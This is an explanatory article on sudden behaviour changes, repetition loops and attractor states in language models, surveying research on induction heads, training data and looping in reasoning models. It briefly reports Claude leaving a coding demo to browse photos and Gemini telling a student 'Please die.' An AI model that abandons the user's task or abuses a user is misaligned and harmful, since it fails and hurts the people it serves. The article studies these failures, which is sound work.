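# Sudden behaviour changes and attractor states in language model conversations

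## What is a sudden flip, and when is a state an attractor?

A chatbot is a language model, a program that continues text, trained to respond as a helpful assistant. Its behaviour usually changes little from one turn to the next, but occasionally it suddenly starts repeating a sentence without end, abandons its task, or drops its polite character. A flip is a change in behaviour that finishes within a few tokens or turns and then persists. An attractor is a state that conversations reach from different starting points and return to after a small disturbance. A flip may lead into an attractor, but either can occur without the other.

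Two episodes from late 2024 made abrupt changes of this kind widely known. In October, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer by reading screenshots and sending mouse and keyboard commands. According to Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude "suddenly took a break from our coding demo" and began looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. In another recording, it accidentally clicked the control that stopped the screen capture, losing all the footage. Claude switched tasks in the Yellowstone episode, whereas the misclick was a single wrong action within the task it was already doing.

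A month later Vidhay Reddy, a 29-year-old student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for homework on the problems of ageing adults. Gemini called him a burden on society and ended its reply with "Please die. Please." Google told CBS News (*Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message*) that language models sometimes give "non-sensical responses" and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. Some forum users suspected that someone had manipulated the chatbot. Reddy denied provoking it, and Google did not answer specific questions about manipulation, so the cause remains unclear.

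*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) lists both episodes as examples of one phenomenon. It explains them by critical windows, the few tokens in which a property of the whole output is decided. Grouping the episodes makes sense as an account of how they began. It is less clear whether either was a flip in the full sense, because the published accounts don't describe how long the change lasted. They don't rule out, for example, that Gemini apologised in its next message.

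### How a model generates text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2-small, an early model with a list of 50,257 tokens, as a worked example. GPT-2-small turns each input token into a vector of 768 numbers and passes the vectors through 12 layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each vector, and a small network then transforms the result. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to compute a score for every token on the list, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

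The software then either picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the draw more random, and setting it near zero amounts to greedy decoding. Entropy, calculated as −Σ p log₂ p, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability, 2 bits when four tokens share it equally, and about 15.6 bits when all 50,257 tokens do.

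The chosen token is added to the end of the input, and the model runs again. With fixed weights, the probabilities for the next token depend only on the context, the text the model can currently read. The context is therefore the state of the system, and every output changes it. In Pakniyat's notation, the new context is the old one plus the new token, cut to the last T tokens, where T is 1,024 for GPT-2-small. A chat differs only in that some of the tokens come from a user or a tool. An unlikely token is added to the context like any other, and it influences every later token until it drops out of the context.

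A chatbot's character comes from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text by many kinds of writers. Post-training then uses example conversations and ratings of the model's answers to adjust it until it replies by default as one helpful character, the Assistant persona. This persona is a strong tendency in the next-token probabilities. The model can abruptly depart from it partly because no persona exists apart from those probabilities to block an out-of-character token.

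### Attractors and how to test for one

The word attractor comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which studies how a state changes as a rule updates it repeatedly. A fixed point is a state that the rule leaves unchanged, and a limit cycle is a closed loop of states that the system visits in order. Either one is an attractor if nearby states move towards it. Its basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. For example, a chatbot might turn hostile when a user is rude and stay hostile after the user becomes polite. This is easy to produce in a chat because the rude messages are still in the context, so a stricter experiment would delete them.

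In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) proved that one modified language-model loop has attractors in the exact sense. The loop used a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and fed back the probability-weighted average of all the token vectors instead of one chosen token, always at the same position after the same prompt. Computer-assisted proofs established an attracting cycle of eight states at one setting and two coexisting attracting cycles, of two and three states, at another. When two attractors exist under identical conditions, the starting point determines where the loop ends up, and this coexistence makes hysteresis possible. At other settings the loop was chaotic. Jones warns that ordinary sampled generation with a growing context is a different system, so the proofs do not carry over to chat.

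For real conversations, evidence of an attractor has to come from experiments. These should show that conversations with different starts converge on the same state, return to it after a disturbance, and stay in it.

Convergence is the easiest to demonstrate. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) started from 1,000 human-written sentences and had eight models paraphrase their own paraphrases for 15 rounds. The texts settled into an alternation in which each paraphrase resembled the one two rounds before. The researchers scored this as one minus the average edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so 1 means perfect alternation. In English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.60 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. For comparison, a single direct paraphrase has an edit distance of 0.68 from its source, which would correspond to a score of 0.32. The starting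 sentences have only the alternation in common at the end, because each largely keeps its meaning and so ends in its own pair of paraphrases.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for shared endpoints in freer exchanges. They had two copies of the same model debate each other (self-play) on each of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They then converted every reply into a vector and subtracted the average for its topic. Conversations by different models started in a common region of the vector space and ended in regions typical of each model. The same pattern appeared when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and selected debates repeated with three random seeds ended at similar points.

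One of Ko and Geiping's statistics is weaker evidence than the trajectories and the repeated runs. It divides the mean squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model by the spread of the model's own endpoints. They read any value above one as separation, and their values run from 1.50 to 4.08. But the ratio exceeds one even when the two sets of endpoints have the same centre, because the squared distance between the sets includes the spread of both. If the sets have equal spread, the ratio is 2 when they overlap completely, and four of the eight models fall below that.

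Testing whether a conversation returns to a state requires disturbing it. Wang and colleagues edited 5% of the text after every round of paraphrasing. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.73 when they substituted synonyms, to 0.66 with random insertions and deletions, and to 0.62 when they swapped words. Some of that fall may come from the edits themselves, which add differences between any two rounds. The cycle persisted through these edits, and also when the researchers switched randomly among four prompts or four models. Jones used a far smaller disturbance, regrouping the requests that the computer processed together, which alters only rounding errors. In the smallest model this changed the text of 7 of 192 periodic loops, where the attractor damps small differences, and of 173 of 192 chaotic ones, where chaos amplifies them.

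An experiment can mistake random variation between runs for a lasting effect of a disturbance. Kaplanski (2026), in *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, ran GPT-4o-mini on its own accumulating output for 30 steps, injected text partway through, and sorted the final states into clusters. About 40 tokens of injected text were enough to make half the runs end in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. But two undisturbed runs of the same prompt also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time because of random sampling, a rate Kaplanski calls the stochastic floor. With this floor subtracted, the largest effect was about 32 percentage points, with 400 tokens.

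Lasting displacement was rarer still, and its frequency depended on how much earlier text the loop kept. When the loop kept only the last 12,000 characters, about 36% of runs given 400 tokens left their original cluster at the injection and were outside it at the end. Only about 16% were still in the cluster where the injection had put them. When the loop kept its full history, the share that left and stayed out passed 50% near 400 tokens and reached 75–80% by 1,500. The same model therefore looked more stable when it could read less of the earlier text.

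### Why greedy decoding must stop or cycle

A model that decodes greedily with a fixed-length window, dropping the oldest token when the window is full, must eventually enter a cycle unless it produces the token that ends its output. The vocabulary and the window are both finite, so there is a finite number N of possible contexts, and each context fully determines the next. If the model doesn't stop, at least one context must have occurred twice after N steps, by the pigeonhole principle. From the second occurrence onwards, the run repeats what followed the first. Pakniyat gives this proof, with N as the upper limit on both when the cycle starts and how long it is.

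That limit is too large to help predict when a cycle will begin. For GPT-2-small, N is about 10⁴⁸¹⁴. For the larger GPT-3, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) count about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions between contexts in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, compared with 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. The proof allows a cycle to begin soon after the window fills or not within the age of the universe.

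It also doesn't explain the loops that users see. While the window is filling, each context is one token longer than the last, so no context can occur twice. If a model with room for 1,024 tokens begins repeating a sentence at token 200, it is repeating text without having revisited a state. Pakniyat calls repetitive looping "a direct consequence" of deterministic rules on a finite set. This is true of the eventual cycle, but early repetition must have another cause.

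A process can return to exactly the same state quickly when the state is small. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a model repeatedly rephrased a sentence, seeing only the latest version each time. With greedy decoding, the output typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few steps. With random sampling, this took longer.

When tokens are sampled at any temperature above zero, every token has some chance of being chosen, unless the software cuts off the improbable ones, so no cycle is inescapable. Zekri and colleagues prove that the long-run frequencies of contexts are then the same whatever the prompt was. In their toy model, with two tokens and a context window of three, the effect of the starting context disappeared after 300 steps at temperature 1 and after 30 at temperature 2, but remained after a million steps at temperature 0.2. A sampled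 conversation therefore has no inescapable attractors, only regions that take a long time to leave. In practice, such a region can be treated as an attractor if leaving it takes longer than the conversation lasts.

### How averages hide flips

Researchers often plot behaviour as an average over conversations at each turn, which can make a set of sudden flips look like a slow drift. Suppose the behaviour score in each of 100 conversations jumps once from 0 to 1, at a turn chosen uniformly at random from 1 to 10. About 10 conversations flip at each turn, so the mean climbs steadily from about 0.1 at turn 1 to 1 at turn 10, although no single conversation ever scores between 0 and 1. If all 100 conversations instead drifted upwards by 0.1 a turn, the curve would look about the same, but the spread of scores would differ. At turn 5, about half of the flipping conversations would be at 0 and the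 rest at 1, while the drifting ones would all be at 0.5.

Group averages can hide sudden changes in individuals. Psychologists have known this since the 1930s, when Krechevsky insisted on studying each animal individually. *Slow or sudden*, an article on animal learning, describes how group averages hide how quickly many animals pass from novice to expert. Estes warned that infinitely many sets of individual curves can produce the same mean curve, and *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* applies the warning to learners who discover a rule suddenly, but at different times. The same thing happens in a model of HIV patients in *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026), where each patient's trend breaks abruptly but the average is smooth because the breaks come at different times.

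One remedy is to record when each conversation changed and analyse those times. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) does this for adversarial dialogues of up to eight turns, using survival analysis, the statistics of waiting times. In the example of 100 conversations, the chance that a conversation flips at a given turn, if it has not already flipped, rises from 1 in 10 at turn 1 to 1 in 2 at turn 9. The mean curve is nearly a straight line and does not show this rise. Another remedy is to align the conversations at their largest jumps. This needs a control, because random noise also has a largest jump, and aligning noise in this way produces a convincing step.

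### Kinds of case

Mode collapse and model collapse sound similar but refer to other things. Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's outputs to a few typical ones across repeated samples. For example, a user who asks for a joke in 100 separate chats gets the same few jokes, though nothing changes within any chat. Model collapse happens across generations of models, when each trains on text that its predecessor generated. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) reports that runs from five random seeds grew more alike over ten such generations, as a measure of the difference between them fell from 0.042 to 0.019. This is also convergence to an attractor, but it happens through changes in the model's weights, which stay fixed during a conversation.

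Changes within a conversation or agent run fall into roughly five kinds. The Yellowstone episode is closest to a persona break, because sticking to the user's task is part of the Assistant persona, but it doesn't fit any of the five neatly.

| Kind of case | What happens | Flip or attractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | The same words, or the same reasoning step, recur without progress | Often a flip into a cycle |
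| Persona break | The model abruptly leaves the Assistant persona, as Gemini did | A flip if it lasts |
| Endpoint of self-play | Two copies of a model end in a similar place from different openings | A candidate attractor, often reached gradually |
| Spiral | Each turn intensifies the tone or belief of the one before | Gradual, though it may end in an attractor |
| Software fault | Decoding or serving software corrupts the output of a sound model | Can look like a flip; ends with the repair |

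## Why does a model start repeating itself and fail to stop?

A model that decodes greedily must eventually cycle, but this doesn't explain loops that begin after a few sentences. Those are mainly caused by self-reinforcement. Each time a pattern appears in the context, even by accident, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. After several repeats, the model may be very unlikely to produce anything else.

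Earlier researchers had noticed single cases of this feedback, and in 2022 Xu, Liu and colleagues measured it systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. Given the opening of an article about a lunar crater, the model used greedy decoding to write one new sentence, then another about the location of "the South Crater", which it repeated over and over. Human writers almost never repeat a sentence back to back, and the rate in Wikitext-103 is 0.02%.

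Xu and colleagues measured the effect of repetition by manually repeating text in the model's context. They used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, repeated each up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token at every repeat. For "I love oranges", this means comparing the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three collections. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. Because this also happened with random strings, the effect doesn't require the text to make sense.

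When a sentence was repeated, its probability rose faster and levelled off higher if it was more likely to begin with. Arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose an earlier copy multiplies a token's odds by 20. A token that started at a probability of 0.3 then reaches about 0.90, while one that started at 0.001 only reaches about 0.02. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, is certain to choose the first but probably not the second. The sentences a model writes under greedy decoding therefore tend to be the ones that repetition reinforces most.

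The effect persists in newer models. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) extended the measurement to 200 repeats and eleven chat and reasoning models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The median token's probability rose steeply over the first few copies and, in most models, slowly after that. After 200 copies, the chance of any token other than the repeated one ranged from about 1 in 400 in Llama-3.2-3B to about 1 in 66 million in Gemma-2-9B.

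### When a loop traps

While a loop continues, each token is known in advance, so the context at every step is known too. Chen and Wang use this to show that the chance that a loop lasts is the product of its chances of continuing at each repeat. Whether the loop traps the model depends on how quickly the chance of escape falls with each repeat.

If a loop has a constant 10% chance of ending at each repeat, only about 0.5% of loops (0.9⁵⁰) survive 50 repeats. If self-reinforcement instead halves the chance at each repeat, starting from 50%, about 29% of loops never end, which is the product (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…. Almost all the escapes happen in the first five repeats. Half of the loops end at the first repeat, and about 30% survive all five. Of those survivors, 97% never end.

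If every escape chance is below one, a loop can last for ever only if the escape chances have a finite sum. The halving chances add up to 1, whereas a constant 0.1 adds up to infinity. The chance that a loop never ends is the product of the 1 − a terms, where a is the escape chance at each repeat. Since the logarithm of 1 − a is close to −a when a is small, this product stays above zero exactly when the sum is finite. Escape chances can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the share of loops that survive m repeats is 1/(m + 1), so all of them eventually end, although their average length is infinite.

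A real model's escape chance can't keep falling as it does in the halving example. It stops falling once copies fill the context window, because another copy no longer changes the context. A sampled loop can still last longer than any practical output. Chen and Wang had Qwen3-4B write 360 structured texts, such as tables and lists, at temperature 0.6 with a limit of 3,000 tokens. When any token could be sampled, 53 of the texts were still looping at the limit. At temperature 1, this fell to 24. Software that discards improbable tokens can reduce the escape chance to exactly zero.

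### How the network copies

The best-understood mechanism behind self-reinforcement is the induction head. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and an induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer. In the context "I love oranges. I love", the earlier head adds to each token's vector a record of the token before it, so the vector for "oranges" records that "love" preceded it. At the final "love", the induction head gives most weight to vectors that record a preceding "love", in this case the one for "oranges", and raises the probability that "oranges" comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, which would explain why random strings also reinforce themselves.

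Extra copies of a phrase may make further repetition more likely because of how some induction heads divide their attention. Saanum (2025) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from *Richard III* seven times and examined the induction heads in one layer. One head attended mainly to the previous copy, while another spread its attention about equally over all of them. For the second kind of head, each extra copy would add another match that points to the same next token and leave less attention for the rest of the text.

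Models acquire this skill because copying is useful. Names and technical terms recur throughout ordinary text, and a model that copies them predicts the text better. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that when a model was trained without reward for the predictions an induction head could get right, its accuracy on repeated random sequences was 66% lower than that of a normally trained model. Induction heads also occur in models of protein sequences. *Induction Meets Biology* described them there in 2026, matching up repeated segments that matter for a protein's structure and function.

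Repetition neurons also contribute to repetition. These are units in the small network inside each layer whose activity increases as a repetition continues. Hiraoka and Inui, who identified them, found that those in middle layers detect repeated patterns and those in higher layers strengthen copying, according to the survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026). In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that the neurons' effect on in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, depends on their layer. By disabling neurons at chosen depths, they could reduce repetition while preserving in-context learning.

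A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a hidden state down into a few active features from a long learned list. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) used such features to induce repetition in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*. They first found the layers that most favoured a repeated word. With inputs such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack", they compared each layer's contribution to the scores of "Jack" and "Jackson", and middle and final layers contributed most. They then boosted the features in those layers one by one while the model answered questions, and counted a feature as a repetition feature if the answers scored at least 0.4 on a measure of repeated words.

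In one layer of GPT-2-small, boosting all the repetition features raised the repetition score on questions that ask for lists from 0.37 to 0.72, while boosting an equal number of other features left it at 0.37. This comparison is partly circular, because Yao and colleagues had selected the repetition features for having this effect. Switching them off is a more informative test, and it lowered the score to 0.19 on list questions but hardly changed it on everyday questions, where it started at only 0.18. In Llama-3.1-8B, the score on list questions fell less, from 0.25 to 0.18. The features that turned up repeatedly concerned names, times and mathematics, so some of them may be ordinary topic features that cause repetition when boosted too far but have no special role in detecting or continuing it.

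### Does one mechanism sustain every loop?

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, tested whether identical loops can have different causes. They cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had Pythia-1.4B continue them with greedy decoding. The model looped in 82% of cases. For the natural condition, they prompted the model with the text up to the point where each loop began. For the induced condition, they prompted it with only the looping passage, repeated twice. The model produced the same loop from both prompts, so any internal difference had to come from how the loop started.

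In the natural condition, the model's predictions were confident from the start, with high probabilities for the looping tokens and low entropy. In the induced condition, they were uncertain at first but quickly became confident around the second cycle. After several cycles, the two conditions looked much the same.

Mahaut and Franzon also estimated how strongly each attention head favoured the loop's next token over the most likely alternative. Two heads favoured the loop in both natural and induced loops, but in natural loops they became strongly active only at the second cycle, when the context contained enough repetition to copy. Other heads were specific to one condition. In natural loops, many heads contributed a little and none pushed significantly against the loop. In induced loops, most heads contributed almost nothing, a few pushed strongly towards the loop, and some pushed against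 it more strongly with each cycle.

For the third comparison they replaced greedy decoding with random sampling from the most probable tokens. When the prompt already contained several copies, induced loops mostly kept the same wording even when many tokens were available. Natural loops more often changed their wording while the output remained repetitive. (The paper's discussion section describes the induced case differently, as keeping the repetition but changing the words.)

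Mahaut and Franzon conclude from these differences that at least two partly independent mechanisms sustain repetition. A plausible reading is that broad support from the preceding text starts a natural loop, and copying takes over once there is something to copy. The evidence for separate mechanisms is suggestive but not decisive. They selected the natural prompts because greedy decoding looped on them, which by itself favours high confidence at the start. They also estimated each head's contribution but did not disable any heads to see whether the loop would stop. In the smallest model they tested, Pythia-70m, the same two heads dominated both conditions, so the division may be weaker in small models.

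Editing the network tests the cause more directly, and it also suggests that there isn't just one. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when asked for long factual lists. In one run, the smallest model was asked to list the 88 constellations. It got most of the first 47 right, then answered "Volans" for the remaining 41 while still numbering them correctly. Such a loop may start when the model runs out of facts. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes a similar proposal, that models repeat earlier text when they can't identify a plausible continuation.

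Reversing the output of one neuron in this model stopped all 13 loops in the 128 runs that Lazaridis and colleagues had used to choose the edit. On 96 new runs, loops fell only from 6 to 4, because the edit stopped five and caused three. Editing two neurons reduced the loops from 6 to 1, but the model then finished fewer of its answers. In the 31-billion-parameter model, the chosen edit removed 1,062 neurons. Across all four models, the chosen edits reduced the number of new runs that looped from 46 to 12 out of 384, although in one model they did no better than random edits of the same size.

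The neurons driving a loop varied, even between runs of the same prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to each loop. In the two models they compared this way, looping runs of the same prompt shared only about 10% and 20% of their top 100 neurons on average. When they silenced the three strongest neurons in the smallest model, four runs still looped and settled on different constellations. This suggests that other neurons can take over. Lazaridis and colleagues don't claim to have found a universal loop circuit.

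### Repetition in the training data

Li, Lan and colleagues argued in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) that the underlying cause is repetition in the training text. They measured repetition as the share of two-word sequences in a passage that duplicate others in it. They sorted each of five text collections by this measure, cut each into six parts of equal word count, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text generated more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold. For a model trained on all of Wikitext-103, the share was 3.6% in human text and 47% in greedy output.

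Sorted text may differ in subject and style as well as repetition, so the correlation could be misleading. Li and colleagues therefore also trained a model on the full collection while hiding each recurring phrase from the attention mechanism with a probability of 0.6, which gave the model less opportunity to learn from repeats. The repeated share of its output fell from 47% to 10%, compared with 38% when they hid text at random at the same rate. This is strong evidence that learning from repeated phrases causes much of the problem. However, the model also became worse at predicting real text, as its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 22.0 to 28.3.

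These results are compatible with the 0.02% that Xu and colleagues found in the same collection, because the two figures measure different things. Writers often reuse short phrases but almost never write the same sentence twice in a row. Training text therefore gives a model many examples of copying and almost none of stopping after a whole sentence has been repeated. Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a target that lowered the probability of each further copy. The model then repeated itself less, without becoming worse at predicting ordinary text.

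Training text doesn't fully determine whether a model gets stuck, though. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models from different families trained on the same dataset, the Pile. Each model started from 96 random pairs of tokens and generated greedily while reading only the last two tokens. Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token forever from 43% of the starts, but GPT-Neo-125m did so from only 5%. Larger GPT-Neo models often reached the token that Pythia got stuck on, the line break, but then moved on to other tokens.

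This comparison is weak evidence about ordinary use because it used a context of only two tokens. When Vera Zúñiga widened the context to 16 tokens, the fixed points disappeared in four of six models. The families also differed in ways other than architecture, including how they split text into tokens, so the cause of the difference remains unknown. The finding doesn't contradict the experiment by Li and colleagues, who changed what a model could learn from and saw its output change.

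Later training also affects how much a model repeats itself. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, the share of duplicated two-word sequences in its output fell from 48% to 15%. Instruction data made from Wikitext-103, which was about twice as repetitive, raised it to 54%. Larger models repeated themselves less, but the improvement shrank beyond 6.7 billion parameters, and a model ten times that size still looped heavily. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), better instruction data and larger models made looping less severe for a time, but it returned with reasoning models, whose training examples are full of backtracking and rechecking.

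## Why do reasoning models loop?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The chain can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and in much of it the model restates the problem, rechecks an earlier step or starts again. Each time, it returns to text already in the context. The model therefore has many chances to start a loop, and self-reinforcement then makes the loop hard to leave.

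OpenThinker3-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, looped under greedy decoding on a problem from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Twelve letters are paired at random into six two-letter words, and the task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The model correctly counted the pairings, then explained over and over that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. It got as far as the pairs containing G, but then returned to the same explanation and never moved past it again.

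The example comes from *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, in which Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 exams. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if any run of 30 consecutive tokens appeared at least 20 times. This definition is deliberately strict. When they required only a run of 10 tokens that appeared ten times, QwQ-32B's loop rate at temperature 0 rose from 4% to 49%, but nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a repeated formula.

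All nine models looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses and the 7-billion-parameter version in 10%. Both had learned from chains of thought written by a teacher model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4% of its responses. A student model that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

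Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy responses to the hardest third of the problems, compared with 13% for the easiest third. Microsoft's two Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck repeating that they would now present it, which can only happen on problems they can solve.

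### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a chain of thought the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and goes back to the start 30% of the time. Going back is always the same action, so it is easy to learn. The correct step varies from problem to problem, and the student cannot distinguish it from four other plausible steps. At best, the student matches the average frequencies in its training data, giving each of the five steps a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14 and going back a probability of 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the student therefore goes back, although the teacher usually moves forward. It does the same each time it returns to that point.

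Pipis and colleagues prove the general version. If the teacher goes back with probability p and the student cannot distinguish n possible steps, the training loss is lowest when the student assigns probability p to going back and (1 − p)/n to each step. Greedy decoding then goes back whenever (1 − p)/n is less than p. This takes at least three indistinguishable steps when p = 0.3 and at least ten when p = 0.1. This may be why ordinary chat models, whose training examples contain little backtracking, often loop less than reasoning models built from them.

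The researchers trained a network with about 85 million parameters on a graph puzzle to see whether a real network behaves this way. A start node leads to a root, five paths lead out from the root, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The training examples were walks that moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice of path at the root. With long paths, the greedy model often went back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, below the 20% expected from picking a path at random. With shorter paths, the network learned which path to choose and stopped looping.

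Making the network smaller brought the loops back. On a version of the short-path puzzle with more node labels, the original 12-layer network never returned from the root to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer network did so about 10 times per puzzle, and a one-layer network about 53 times. (These numbers come from a corrected version of the paper. The original code had failed to mask padding tokens in training, so Pipis and colleagues retrained the small networks. The error did not affect their tests of the open models.)

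Evidence from the real models is more limited but supports the same conclusion. The researchers cut the letter-pairing response just before its final loop and had both the student and the teacher continue it 50 times at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. The student clearly gave too little probability to making progress. The proof assumes that the missing probability is spread over steps the student cannot distinguish, but the test doesn't establish this.

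### When the same mistake keeps coming back

A model can also loop while moving forward each time. On another AIME problem, about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, OpenThinker3-1.5B made an algebra mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again, several times in a row.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the graph puzzle by removing the hard choice. The training walks now picked one of the five paths at random and returned to the start only from a dead end. A perfectly trained network would give each path a probability of 0.2, and the actual network's errors were around 0.05. These errors persisted between visits to the start. From one visit to the next, the most probable path stayed the same 80% of the time and the second most probable 60% of the time. If the errors had changed with each visit, they would have done little harm, because greedy decoding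 would have tried different paths. The network cannot simply have been copying its earlier moves, because the second most probable path also tended to stay the same, and greedy decoding doesn't take that path.

Because of these small, lasting errors, the greedy network failed to reach the goal in more than half of the puzzles. It went down its most visited path almost 12 times on average. When trained instead on walks that slightly favoured untried paths, the greedy network never repeated a path and solved every puzzle.

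Once a loop has started, a tiny amount of looping text in the training data can make it much harder to leave. In the puzzle with the hard choice, the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training walks with endless walks back and forth between the start and the root. In networks trained on this mixture, the probability of going back climbed towards 1 as a loop continued. Without the looping walks, it stayed near 0.3 or drifted down.

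These few examples suffice because ordinary walks rarely make several round trips in a row. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the root and back with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so it makes five round trips in a row with probability of about 0.0004, while a looping walk always does. After five round trips, the chance that the walk is a looping one has therefore risen from 0.1% to about 71%, and predicting another round trip is usually correct. In one version of the puzzle, at temperature 0.2, the looping walks raised the average number of returns from 6 to 34.

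Real training data contains text of this kind, and developers can screen for some of it. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes a check for stuck loops of tool calls in the recorded search sessions used for training.

A looping context can make even a stronger model loop. When QwQ-32B took over the divisibility problem at the student's first contradiction, it found the mistake in all five greedy continuations. But when it took over much later, after the student had looped many times and begun repeating a single line, it repeated that line in all five.

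### Circling in meaning, then in words

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens around the moment a loop begins. They built LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks chosen to provoke loops, with 100 of each of seven types. Three types are long calculations: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are Tower of Hanoi puzzles, path planning, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, and puzzles about what a group of logicians can deduce.

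They distinguished numerical loops, in which a block of digits recurs for more than 500 tokens, from statement loops, in which the same sentences recur. At temperature 0.6, numerical loops were common in every type of open model, at rates of 9–30% in reasoning models and 14–25% in ordinary chat models and base models (those that have only had pretraining). Statement loops were mostly limited to reasoning models, at 4–45%, compared with less than 3% in the others. Qwen3-8B allows a closer comparison because its base version is also public. It had statement loops in 10.4% of tasks, compared with 1.7% for the base version. These tasks were designed to cause trouble. On 200 graduate-level questions from an existing test, no model looped more than 7.5% of the time.

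When a model starts repeating itself verbatim, the entropy of its next-token probabilities falls abruptly towards zero. Its hidden states also converge. Duan and colleagues compared the hidden state of the same word, such as "But", from one repeat to the next, and found that after several repeats the two vectors pointed in almost exactly the same direction.

The reasoning often starts to circle before the text repeats verbatim. Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 clusters by their average final-layer hidden states, which tended to group sentences with similar meanings. In the statement loops they plotted, the chain of thought began to cycle through the same few clusters while its wording was still changing. Typical sentences in these clusters were "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." The researchers used the delay between this cycling and verbatim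 repetition to build an early-warning method.

Duan and colleagues argue that words such as "Wait" and "But" help trigger statement loops. These words tend to occur where the model's next-token entropy is high, because the reasoning could continue in many ways. In a comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal responses, both the number of such words and the share of attention they received peaked just before repetition began. This is a correlation, so being stuck could produce both the hesitant words and the loop. Duan and colleagues did not remove the words to see whether the loops stopped.

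These words also rarely open the repeated passage. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026 by a company that develops small language models, counted the first token of the first repeat in about 20,000 loops. The most common was "the", at 11%, while "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But" together accounted for 8%. Hesitation may still lead a model towards a loop, even if the repeat usually starts with a different word.

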